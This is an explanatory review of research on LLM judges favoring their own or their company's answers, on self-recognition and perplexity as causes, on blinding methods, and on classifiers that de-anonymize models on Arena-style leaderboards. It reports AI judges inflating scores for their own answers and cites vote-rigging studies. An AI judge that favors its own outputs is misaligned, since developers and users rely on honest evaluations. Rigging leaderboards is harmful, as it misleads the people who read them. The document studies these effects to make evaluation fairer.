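*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families favor answers from their own family when names are hidden. No judge graded its own answers. Across 9,312 pairwise judgments, counting ties as half a vote, the Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the votes in their comparisons, while the other three judges gave them 54.4%. Yi's answers received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other three. Both judges favored their own family by 7.6 percentage points relative to the other judges.

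Comparing each judge's votes for its own family with its votes for other families gives very different results, with a bias of 16.0 points for Qwen and −0.4 for Yi. These differ because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. Across the four families, this measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the answers.

With the corrected measure, all four judges favored their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. The effect did not shrink after accounting for two human annotators' blind verdicts on some of the same pairs, although the annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs they judged. The judges also found text from their own family easier to predict, which is one possible cause.

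### Eight models and 620 clinical questions

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested newer models and let them judge their own answers. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen team, answered 620 questions that practicing American doctors had submitted to a medical search service. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question from best to worst, with the answers unnamed and in random order. The study's 13,760 judgments comprise these 4,960 rankings, 6,400 rankings of simulated consultations and 2,400 judgments from two side tests.

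The main measure is Answer Rank Bias, the average rank that the seven outside judges give an answer minus the rank that its own model gives it:

$$\text{Answer Rank Bias}_j = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kj} - r_{jj}$$

Here $r_{kj}$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer. Rank 1 is best, so a positive result means that the model ranks its own answer more favorably than the others do.

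GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, ranked its own answers above 89.5% of their rivals. On average, 0.74 of the seven rivals ranked higher, so its own answers had an average rank of 1.74. The outside judges gave the same answers an average rank of about 4.67, a difference of 2.93 places. The published difference, which also corrects for the order of the answers, is 2.94.

The table gives the figures for all eight. The ranks follow from the published win rates and overall averages.

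| Judge | Rank it gave its own answers | Rank from outside judges | Answer Rank Bias | Win rate it gave itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | +2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | 56.8% |
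| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 18.8% |

Every judge favored its own answers, by 1.22 places on average (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). In the simulated consultations, the average was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

Win rates alone would have been a misleading measure of self-preference. Opus picked its own answers in 99.4% of their comparisons, the highest rate in the table, but the outside judges also ranked its answers highest. The two Qwen models picked against their own answers in most comparisons, yet both ranked those answers higher than the other judges did.

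Answer Rank Bias also has a weakness, because an answer can't rise above first place. The outside judges ranked Opus's answers at 2.0, so Opus's bias could hardly have exceeded 1.0, and it came close to that limit. Qwen 3.5 122B could have raised its own answers by more than five places and raised them by 0.73. Opus may therefore prefer its own answers much more strongly than the two figures suggest.

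### What changed when the judges saw the names

For 200 of the questions, Ansari and colleagues repeated the rankings with the correct model name on every answer. The average bias fell from +1.24 places without names to +1.15 with them, whereas it should have risen if self-preference depended on knowing who wrote each answer. The drop of 0.09 places was statistically significant overall (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.15), but Opus was the only individual judge with a significant drop.

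This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments in which labels changed ratings a good deal, because Answer Rank Bias can't detect an effect that is the same for all judges. In the experiment by Saraf and colleagues, posts did better under Claude's name with more than one judge. Suppose that seeing Claude's name makes all eight judges move Opus's answers up by half a place. The rank Opus gives its own answers and the rank other judges give them both improve by half a place, so the difference between them stays the same. The test shows that names didn't make judges favor their own answers more than other judges did. Comparing an answer's average rank with and without the names would show whether a famous name helped it with everyone.

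All the labels in this test were also true, so Claude's name added little information for a judge that already favored Claude's answers for their wording or reasoning. A label is more likely to change the result when it is false, or when the items contain no prose by the models, as in the experiment by Chae and colleagues, where judges showed no clear self-preference without labels.

The wording of the label matters too. "Your own selection" directly marks an item as the judge's own, but the name GPT-5.6 Sol does so only if the judge can identify itself as GPT-5.6 Sol, which a model called through an API may be unable to do.

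Finally, a judge that scores one answer at a time has nothing to compare it with and may rely on the label to decide between a 4 and a 5, whereas a judge that ranks eight answers can compare their contents. This can't be the whole explanation, because rankings can also magnify small preferences, and the outside judges ranked several of the models close together. But scores and ranks can give different results for the same judge. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.2 places higher. Terra may be a strict grader of everyone's answers, but a study that collected only scores would have found that Terra was biased against its own.

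Nobody has yet run the experiment that would separate these explanations. It would have judges rank the same answers with the names swapped and tell some of them which answer was supposedly their own.

### Rubrics and separate criteria

Giving judges a list of criteria made almost no difference to their bias in a study by Ansari and colleagues. In the main test, the judges scored each answer for accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness before ranking the answers, and the average bias was 1.22 places. In one of the side tests, they ranked the answers to 100 questions without these criteria, and the average was 1.26. A more detailed rubric might still reduce favoritism, because these criteria are broad and the judges didn't have to base their rankings on the scores.

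Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested much narrower criteria. One set of tasks had instructions such as "no commas", and another required code that passed specific tests. A program can check both, so the researchers knew whenever a judge had wrongly passed an answer. They divided the rate at which a judge passed its own failed answers by the rate at which it passed those of unrelated models. A judge that passes 12% of its own failed answers and 10% of unrelated models' has a ratio of 1.2, and a judge with no self-preference has a ratio of 1.

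On the simple instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of the ratios were statistically significant. On the code, most judges clearly favored themselves. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B and 20.2 for GPT-5. Despite its high ratio, GPT-5 was correct in 97% of its verdicts on the code. A judge that makes so few mistakes can have a very high ratio without passing much faulty code.

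The bias mattered more on HealthBench, a medical test whose criteria include matters of judgment such as tone. Compared with the majority verdict of five judges, and after adjusting for general leniency, GPT-5 raised its own score by 4.6 points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B, a small model, raised its own by 10.9. The bias affected criteria about communication and emergency referrals more than those about accuracy, and criteria about following instructions were among the least affected.

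Rubrics seem to reduce self-preference compared with a direct choice between two answers. On the simple instructions, Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference in pairwise choices than with yes-or-no criteria. But asking for a single overall score did about as well as using separate criteria, so most of the benefit may come from not putting the judge's answer next to another model's, and little from the detail of the rubric.

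Yang and colleagues reduced the bias while keeping the pairwise format. Their judges chose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of the five choices decided the winner. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in the four models they tested, all of which strongly preferred their own answers. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction for the other three was less than 20%. The paper also describes the baseline as scoring each answer separately. If so, the new method changed the format as well as splitting up the decision. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first did not reliably reduce the bias, and sometimes made it slightly worse.

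In the study by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote of judges from five model families showed less self-preference than the judges did individually and was at least as accurate, but some bias remained.

### How much of self-preference is a measurement artifact

The argument that self-preference is an artifact is convincing for the older measures. How often a judge prefers its own answers mostly reflects how good those answers are, and how often it votes for its own wrong answers mostly reflects how hard the questions are. The direction of the bias also varies between studies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored itself in Spiliopoulou and colleagues' data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavored itself in Yang and colleagues' data, and Claude Sonnet 5 favored itself in Ansari and colleagues' data. These are different versions, but the contrast is a reason not to treat self-preference as a fixed trait of a brand.

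Difficulty does not fully explain the high ratios. Pombal and colleagues divided the programming answers into four levels by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them. If hard cases alone had produced the high ratios, the ratios should have fallen to about 1 within each level. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four levels. gpt-oss-120B's ratio was only 1.1 on the hardest level, so difficulty may account for much of that model's apparent bias. This check is less exact than replacing the answer to a particular question, because answers at the same level can still contain different bugs.

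Part of the dispute is about what counts as self-preference. Suppose a model recommends the wrong dose of a drug because it is mistaken about the correct one. As a judge, it then approves that answer while the outside judges reject it. Answer Rank Bias counts this as self-preference. The replacement test doesn't if the other model recommended the same wrong dose, because the judge would approve that answer too. A hospital choosing between models needs to know about the error in either case, since it gives the judge's own model an undeserved advantage, while a developer trying to fix the judge needs to know whether authorship affects its ratings or it has simply learned something false.

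Agreement among outside judges isn't proof of quality either. Ansari and colleagues had not completed their blinded review by doctors, so Sol may have been right about its own answers and the seven other judges wrong. LLM judges may also share biases, which a larger panel of them would not remove. In the same study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that LLM judges' ratings of a response's wordiness correlated with its length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

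This objection doesn't apply to the average result. Eight answers to a question take ranks 1 to 8, so their average rank is 4.5 whatever the correct order is. If every judge ranked its own answer correctly, the ranks that judges gave their own answers would also average 4.5, but they averaged about 3.4. As a group, the judges therefore ranked their own answers about 1.1 places too high, even if the outside judges were wrong about every answer. Random errors wouldn't produce this, because a judge that ranked at random would put its own answer at 4.5 on average.

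This calculation assumes that one correct ranking exists. Two careful doctors might rank the same answers differently because one values brevity and the other completeness, and a model could likewise write the kind of answer it rates highly as a judge. The calculation also can't identify which judges are at fault, so Sol's figure of 2.94 is much less certain than the group's average. Completing the doctors' review would show whether Sol overrated its own answers or the other judges underrated them.

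## Attempts to remove signs of authorship from the text

LLM judges tend to rank their own answers too high even when the answers carry no names, so something in the text must influence them. One possible cause is self-recognition, where the judge identifies its own answer and favors it for that reason. Another is familiarity, where the judge favors wording it can easily predict, and its own wording is usually the most predictable. Removing signs of authorship from the text should make the grading fair if the cause is self-recognition. Bias from familiarity doesn't depend on identifying the author, so the judge would also overrate a rival that writes in a similar way.

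### Training judges to recognize their own text

In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues argued that models can recognize their own writing. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles from the XSum and CNN/DailyMail datasets. They then showed each model one of its own summaries next to one by another model or a person and asked, in separate prompts, which summary it had written and which it preferred. The scores show the model's average confidence in its own summary, from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no recognition or no preference.

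GPT-4 scored 0.67 for self-recognition and 0.71 for self-preference on XSum, and 0.75 and 0.91 on CNN/DailyMail. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 mostly scored close to 0.5. Human annotators preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's only 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time, so quality alone doesn't seem to explain GPT-4's preference for its own summaries.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, training it further on a small set of examples. Some versions learned to pick out their own summaries, and others learned unrelated tasks as a control. The table shows their scores on CNN/DailyMail.

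| GPT-3.5 | Recognition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Trained to recognize its XSum summaries | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Trained to recognize its CNN/DailyMail summaries | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Trained to pick the longer CNN/DailyMail summary | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Trained to pick the CNN/DailyMail summary with more vowels | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The training didn't include questions about which summary GPT-3.5 preferred, yet its preference for its own summaries rose along with its ability to recognize them. The control versions showed the same linear relationship between recognition and preference. Panickssery and colleagues took this as evidence that recognition causes preference and that other effects of fine-tuning don't explain the link.

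But the controls also suggest that recognition training could simply have taught GPT-3.5 to pick its own summary in reply to any question about two summaries. The version trained to pick the longer summary seems to have kept doing so whether the question was about authorship or quality. The prompts were very similar, and all required the answer "1" or "2". The results for Llama 2 were also less consistent. After training on CNN/DailyMail, its recognition score on that collection rose from 0.51 to 0.59, while its preference score stayed at about 0.50.

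In another test, the researchers added the source's name after each summary. GPT-4's preference for its own XSum summaries was 0.73 with correct names and 0.32 with the names swapped, and GPT-3.5's fell from 0.61 to 0.46. On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4's score fell only from 0.94 to 0.89, and Llama 2's scores barely changed on either dataset. Source labels can therefore reverse a judge's preference, but this doesn't show that a judge identifies the source of unlabeled summaries.

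The models' preference for their own summaries is also in doubt. In the replacement test by Roytburg and colleagues, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose other models' worse summaries more often than their own.

### Claiming authorship of the better text

When a model has to identify which of two texts it wrote, it may pick the one it rates higher. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, call this the quality heuristic. They tested 21 models on responses to 250 prompts covering summaries, conversation, safety questions and code. The models were nearly always right when the other text came from a much weaker model, but often did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one. They gave similar answers when asked about quality instead of authorship. Differences in preference accounted for 61–89% of the variation in recognition, depending on the type of text.

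A judge could also claim a text as its own because it likes the text, which would make preference the cause of recognition. Panickssery and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning improved a model's summaries and found that it did not. Their check does not rule out this explanation, because a judge can use its opinion of the existing summaries to guess who wrote them.

Models still recognize their own writing to some extent after differences in quality are accounted for. Using Arena ratings, St. Amand and colleagues estimated how accurately each model would tell its own texts from those of an equally strong model. Average accuracy was 60% when the model saw both texts and 54% when it saw one at a time, compared with 50% by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 75% to 51%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 72% to 62%. In a harder test in *Know Thyself?* (2025), models had to identify which of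 ten models had written a text, and they did about as well as chance.

St. Amand and colleagues also trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B to claim text by a Qwen model as its own. When it later ranked several models' answers to 805 instructions, it put Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher than before the training. After a Qwen model was trained to claim text by the larger gpt-oss-120B, it ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher. This is better evidence than the 2024 experiment because ranking several answers is less like the training task. However, the training might have made the judges like the other model's style without making them treat it as their own. Llama 3.1 8B, trained to recognize its own text, ranked that text lower in five of seven versions of the experiment. Training can link recognition to preference in some models, but ordinary judges haven't had this training.

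### Familiarity and perplexity

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, argued that judges favor familiar text, whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. A language model gives each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word) a probability. If the $N$ words of a text had probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, then

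$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N)^{-1/N}$$

Suppose a model reads "The meeting will" and then "begin at noon", and gives the last three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Replacing "noon" with "midday" keeps the meaning, but if the model gives "midday" a probability of 0.001, the product falls to 1/8,000 and the perplexity rises to 20, so the phrase is much less familiar to the model.

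Wataoka and colleagues used 33,000 Arena conversations in which people had voted on pairs of answers. They had six open models judge the pairs and calculated each answer's perplexity under each model. Four of the six favored the answer with lower perplexity more strongly than the human voters did, and to about the same extent whether or not one of the answers was their own. On average, all six also assigned lower perplexity to their own answers than to other models' answers. Together, these tendencies would produce self-preference even if the models didn't recognize their own answers.

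GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference of the study's eight judges, but the researchers had to leave it out of this test because they couldn't obtain its word probabilities. One of their examples suggests a different cause for its self-preference. When a user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. The human voter preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own, perhaps because it judged the explanation necessary.

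Pombal and colleagues tested both explanations by calculating their self-preference ratio, where 1 means no bias, for nine open judges. If familiarity were the only cause, the ratio should be about 1 among answers of similar perplexity. In the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity, it was 1.48 for code (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61), 1.03 for medical answers and 0.94 for simple instructions. The other quarters contained too few of the judges' own answers to be informative. Familiarity therefore doesn't seem to explain all of the self-preference on code, but for medical answers and simple instructions there was little self-preference left for recognition to explain.

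The same study split the judges' own failed answers by whether the judge identified them as its own. For code, the ratio was 1.88 when it did and 0.72 when it did not. Recognition could explain this difference, but so could the quality heuristic. A judge that misses a bug may pass the program and, because it judges the program to be good, also identify it as its own.

In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a judge's preferences correlated with differences in perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, or 9–16% of the variation. The study compared answers in different languages, so the correlation may be stronger or weaker when both answers are in English.

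### Synonyms and paraphrases

Panickssery and colleagues suggested altering the text so that judges couldn't recognize their own writing, and checking whether self-preference fell. Mahbub and Feng (2026) did this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* with five judges: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. The models answered multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of around 4,200 words, and gave a short reason for each choice. Each judge then compared its own answer with another model's, in both orders, and the researchers discarded verdicts that changed with the order.

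The study focused on harmful self-preference, where a judge prefers its own wrong answer to another model's correct one. Among pairs in which only the other model's answer was correct, the judges' claims of authorship correlated with their preferences at 0.63.

The researchers then had a Llama model outside the panel replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. All five judges became more likely to choose the other model's correct answer. Mahbub and Feng give exact figures for four additional judges.

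| Judge | Chose own wrong answer, original | With two synonyms | Recognized own answer, original | With two synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.2% | 66.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 71.2% | 67.8% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 71.7% | 68.6% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39.4% | 36.1% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Harmful self-preference fell by 3 to 7 percentage points, a large drop for a two-word change, but three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Mistral's results are hard to explain if judges prefer their own answers because they recognize them. It identified its own answers only 8% of the time, yet it had the highest rate of harmful self-preference and the largest drop. The recognition figures cover all answers, not just the wrong ones, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

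A second task, which used computer programs, raises the same doubt. Another model rewrote the judges' faulty programs in a different style without changing what they did. When Llama 3.3 70B compared its own programs with GPT-3.5's, it chose the correct one 23% of the time before the rewriting and 55% afterwards. It recognized its own programs about 14% of the time both before and after. Judging by the percentages, this comparison included only about 22 programs.

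Mahbub and Feng checked whether the synonyms had worked by making the answers worse. Annotators compared the original and altered answers blind, and their 2,500 judgments showed no difference in quality, which makes that explanation unlikely. The LLM judges also reacted less to the same changes when the answer belonged to another model. The researchers saw this as evidence of recognition, but the experiment can't separate recognition from familiarity, which would produce the same result. A model usually writes words to which it assigns high probability, so an unexpected synonym should raise the text's perplexity more for that model than for others. Some detectors of AI-written text rely on this effect, and Mahbub and Feng took the idea of making small changes from them.

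Next, each judge paraphrased the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. The judges then chose their own wrong answers more often and became better at identifying them as their own. The researchers had expected the paraphrasing to reduce self-preference further.

Mahbub and Feng conclude that after rewriting the other answer, the judges relied on the answers' content. A judge that had chosen option B still treated B as correct, so it preferred the answer supporting B and identified that answer as its own. Neither recognition of style nor familiar wording predicts this result, because the rewriting left less difference in style to recognize and should have made the other answer's wording more familiar to the judge.

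The two treatments differ in more than strength, though, because the synonyms changed the judge's answer and the paraphrase changed the other model's. A judge that misunderstood the story could also weaken a correct argument while paraphrasing it. A fairer test would have an outside model rewrite both answers, but Mahbub and Feng didn't test changes to both.

One experiment tested style against opinion by having the judge write a reason for the other model's option, and the other model write a reason for the judge's option. The three larger judges became more likely to choose the other model's correct option when it came with a reason they had written. The two smaller judges became less accurate. The larger judges may have been drawn to their own style, or they may have written more convincing reasons.

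Two answers paraphrased into the same style can look fully blinded when they are not, because a judge that misread the story will still favor any answer based on the same misreading. That preference isn't necessarily favoritism toward an author. In Roytburg and colleagues' replacement test on reading questions from the same collection, Llama 4 Scout chose its own wrong answers 6.5 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, but Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B chose theirs 6.5 and 7.6 points less often. For those two judges, the original problem seems to have been poor judgment. Mahbub and Feng point out that eliminating self-preference completely would require judges to disregard their own beliefs about what is correct.

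### Blinding an LLM judge in practice

No single step covers all the ways in which a judge can come to favor an answer.

| Step | What it closes | What it leaves open | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove names and metadata | Labels and self-naming | Style and content | Little, except for questions about AI models |
| Randomize the order | Position as a clue to the source | Everything in the text | Twice as many judgments if the judge sees both orders |
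| Neutralize the wording | Some clues in style, and some familiarity | Opinions and errors shared with the judge | The judge grades an altered text |
| Use judges from other model families | Self-recognition and much of the familiarity | Errors that many models share | The best judge may be unavailable |

**Names and metadata.** The developer should remove headings, filenames (which changed scores in Popov's experiments) and sentences that identify a response's model or company. The grading prompt shouldn't state which model the judge is, and the responses should appear as text from the user. If the developer has to replace a name, they should use the same placeholder in every response. These changes should rarely make a judge less accurate, except on questions about AI companies, where removing the names could make a correct answer meaningless.

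If a developer always shows the new model's answer first, a judge that favors the first answer will favor the new model. In experiments by Panickssery and colleagues, swapping the order reversed GPT-4's preference in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%. Randomizing the order balances this bias over many questions. Showing each pair in both orders balances it on every question, but the developer must then decide what to do when the two verdicts disagree. Mahbub and Feng discarded such cases, and Pombal and colleagues counted them as ties. Discarding them probably removes many of the closest comparisons and so makes the difference between two models look larger than it is. Showing the judge one answer at a time avoids order bias and makes self-recognition harder, but the judge then has to apply a consistent standard from one answer to the next.

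Small wording changes do limited damage but leave most of the bias in place. Mahbub and Feng swapped in two synonyms and measured judges' overall accuracy, including cases in which the judge's own answer was correct. Accuracy rose for six of nine judges, by up to 5.4%, but fell by 2.8% for DeepSeek-V3, one of the more capable judges. A full rewrite is riskier because it can introduce errors and remove differences in clarity or tone that the test is supposed to measure. It therefore suits factual answers and code better than essays. A developer can at least run rewritten code to check that it still behaves the same way, and Mahbub and Feng had to discard about 2% of their rewritten programs. An outside model should rewrite every answer, since altering only one side could help or harm that side.

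Developers with access to a judge's hidden states could try to suppress the bias there instead of changing the text. Mahbub and Feng estimate that an earlier method of this kind reversed about half of the decisions in which judges correctly favored their own answers, which is much more harm than the synonyms caused.

**Other model families.** Replacing the judge is the only one of these steps that can help whether the cause is recognition, familiarity or a shared mistake. Stopping a model from judging itself isn't enough, because it may also favor other models from the same company. In the code test by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own programs had failed. It also passed about 22% of those failed by gpt-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, but only 2% on average of those failed by other companies' models. Pombal and colleagues, citing Li and colleagues,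 note that even a judge from a different company may favor a model that learned from the judge's output.

The accuracy lost by replacing a judge depends on which other judges are available. On code, 95% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts were correct, compared with 97% of GPT-5's and 77% of Gemma 3 27B's. Using GPT-5 to judge other companies' programs and Claude to judge GPT-5's would create a new bias. Claude wrongly passed an average of 17% of other companies' failed tests, so GPT-5's programs would get the more lenient judge. Avoiding this bias requires using the same judges for every answer in a comparison.

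If the comparison includes models from all the major companies, there may be no capable outside judge left, and the main alternative is a mixed panel. A majority vote of five judges from different families, including GPT-5, reduced the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20.2 to 4.2. However, the five judges tended to pass the same faulty programs, agreeing more often than chance would predict on tests that every model's program had failed. Pombal and colleagues found that the accuracy of a panel's members mattered more than the number of families, so adding weak judges for variety may not help. Wataoka and colleagues suggest giving a judge less weight when it finds an answer very predictable, but this requires word probabilities, which they couldn't get for GPT-4.

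## Tests of whether anonymous models can be identified

A response keeps most of its style after the names are removed and a few words are changed. Researchers have measured how identifiable that style is by giving a program examples from known models and having it identify the source of new responses, a task they call de-anonymization. The best programs are often right more than 90% of the time. But most of these tests are easier than identifying a model in an ordinary Arena vote, so the figures don't show how often someone could do it there.

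### Why word choice identifies a model

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 responses each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier to identify the source model, using 10,000 responses from each, and tested it on the rest. It was correct 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. When choosing between only two models, it was correct at least 97.2% of the time.

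The researchers then shuffled the words in each response. The classifier's accuracy barely fell, so it could identify the models mostly from how often each word appeared.

Word frequencies differ between models because there are many equally good ways to say the same thing. A writer can introduce a conclusion with "overall", "in short" or "ultimately". Models trained on different data and different human feedback assign these options different probabilities, and each model's tendencies persist across millions of conversations. In the examples by Sun, Yin and colleagues, one model often opened with "Certainly!" and another with "Based on the text provided".

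A single word choice is weak evidence of which model wrote a response, but the evidence adds up quickly. Suppose a response contains 12 word choices, and model A is 1.5 times as likely as model B to make each one. If the choices are independent and the two models were equally likely initially, the odds that A wrote the response are $1.5^{12} \approx 130$ to 1. Real word choices are not independent, since a formal opening makes a formal ending more likely, so 12 of them would be weaker evidence than this, but a response of several hundred words contains far more than 12.

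Models can still be identified when the layout of their responses is restricted. In a test with four smaller models, accuracy was 96.3% on ordinary responses, 93.0% when the models had to write one paragraph of at most 100 words, and 91.4% when they had to write plain text without lists or bold type. Accuracy stayed above 90% when another LLM rephrased or translated the responses, presumably because models also differ in the content of their responses. Rewriting every response in a neutral style therefore makes identification harder but does not prevent it.

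Identification is less reliable between closely related models. The classifier picked the right one of four sizes of Qwen2.5 only 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Identification is also less reliable when a person has supplied most of the text. *Beyond Via* (2026) tested a classifier on abstracts of academic papers that LLMs had polished. That classifier picked the right model family about 60% of the time from four options and 80–90% of the time from two. An Arena visitor who asks two models to correct an email would probably see fewer clues to the models' identities than one who asks for a story.

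### Accuracy on arena-style responses

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, tested 22 models from Arena's ranking. They trained simple classifiers to distinguish each model's responses from those of the others by how often each word appeared. On the types of question that best revealed the model, accuracy was above 95% for most models. On everyday questions in English, it was between 92% and 96% for the seven models with detailed results. Classifiers that used only the number of words in a response were 67–78% accurate. The researchers estimate that collecting all the training responses cost at most $440, or $2.20 for each of 200 questions.

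The test was easier than identifying a model in an ordinary Arena vote, for two reasons. Half of the responses came from the model the classifier was trying to identify, whereas any given model writes only a small fraction of the responses on Arena. Each classifier had also trained on other responses to the same question. This is realistic for an attacker, who can choose the question, but not for someone trying to identify which model answered a new question.

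*InterPol* (Cho and Kim, 2026) tested a detector of the same name on new questions. The detector is a small language model that scores how much a response resembles the target model's. Cho and Kim collected responses from 12 models to real Arena questions and kept 200 questions for the final test. In each comparison, the detector had to pick the target's response from a pair that also included another model's. The last column of the table shows a separate test against seven models with similar Arena ratings.

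| Target | Response length | Word counts | InterPol | InterPol, similarly rated rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.6% | 70.9% | 90.8% | 94.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.9% | 85.1% | 94.6% | 98.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.2% | 88.7% | 100% | 80.6% |

Word counts did worse here than in the tests by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, probably in large part because the questions were new. InterPol made up much of the difference. The extra computing cost about $1.14 per target model, excluding the cost of collecting the responses. The detector also identified a newer model, GPT-5, 96.0% of the time.

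InterPol was much less accurate on some pairs of models than its averages suggest. It distinguished GPT-4o from the smaller GPT-4o mini only 74% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from the Chinese model GLM-4.6 only 58% of the time, not far above chance. In another test, its average accuracy was 92.9% against models it had trained on and 85.4% against models it had not, a drop that matters on a site that keeps adding new models.

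A more serious limitation is that one response in every test pair came from the target, so the detector only had to pick the response more like the target's. Most pairs on Arena contain no response from the target, and a detector would first have to filter those out. The table doesn't give InterPol's false positive rate on such pairs.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, tested a classifier that chose among 25 models. It was right about 79% of the time on responses that the researchers had generated themselves. They also collected responses by three of the models from the Arena site. On questions outside its training data, the classifier identified the model behind 161 of 180 of these responses. Identification can therefore work on the site's own output, but three models are too few to establish a general rate.

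### Identification without special training

By late 2026, recognizing the largest companies' models no longer required training a detector. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 developers write short stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They gave leading LLMs one text at a time and asked who had made the model that wrote it. The LLMs had no web access, no list of candidates and no samples to compare. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right company for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models.

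The LLMs were right at most 35% of the time on texts from the other eight developers. They usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT. Desai and colleagues suggest that distillation, which means training a model on another model's output, may explain these mistakes. Even an easily recognized style can therefore be a poor guide to which company made the model.

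Almost anyone could afford this method. In a related task in the same study, GPT-6.1 Sol judged whether texts were written by a person or an AI, which cost $27 per 1,000 documents of about 750 words each. The study's results may not fully apply to Arena, where many responses are shorter or are mostly code.

These results also matter for LLM judges, because a current judge might be able to identify the company behind most of the responses it grades. Earlier models did only slightly better than chance at recognizing their own text once quality was taken into account. The LLMs in the study did not grade anything, so it doesn't show whether a judge identifies the company without being asked, or whether doing so would change its scores.

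### Why most alarms can be false

A detector that is right 95% of the time can still be wrong in most of the cases in which it claims to have found the target. This happens when the target is rare. Min and colleagues counted more than 190 models on Arena, so if the site draws two at random, a given model appears in about 1% of pairs. Suppose that a detector errs 5% of the time either way. It misses the target in 5% of the pairs that contain it and raises a false alarm on 5% of the pairs that don't. In 10,000 pairs, the results would be:

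| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target present | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Target absent | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The detector is right about 9,500 of the 10,000 pairs, but only 95 of its 590 alarms are correct, or about 16%. The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which combines the detector's error rates with how common the target is:

$$P(\text{target} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.16$$

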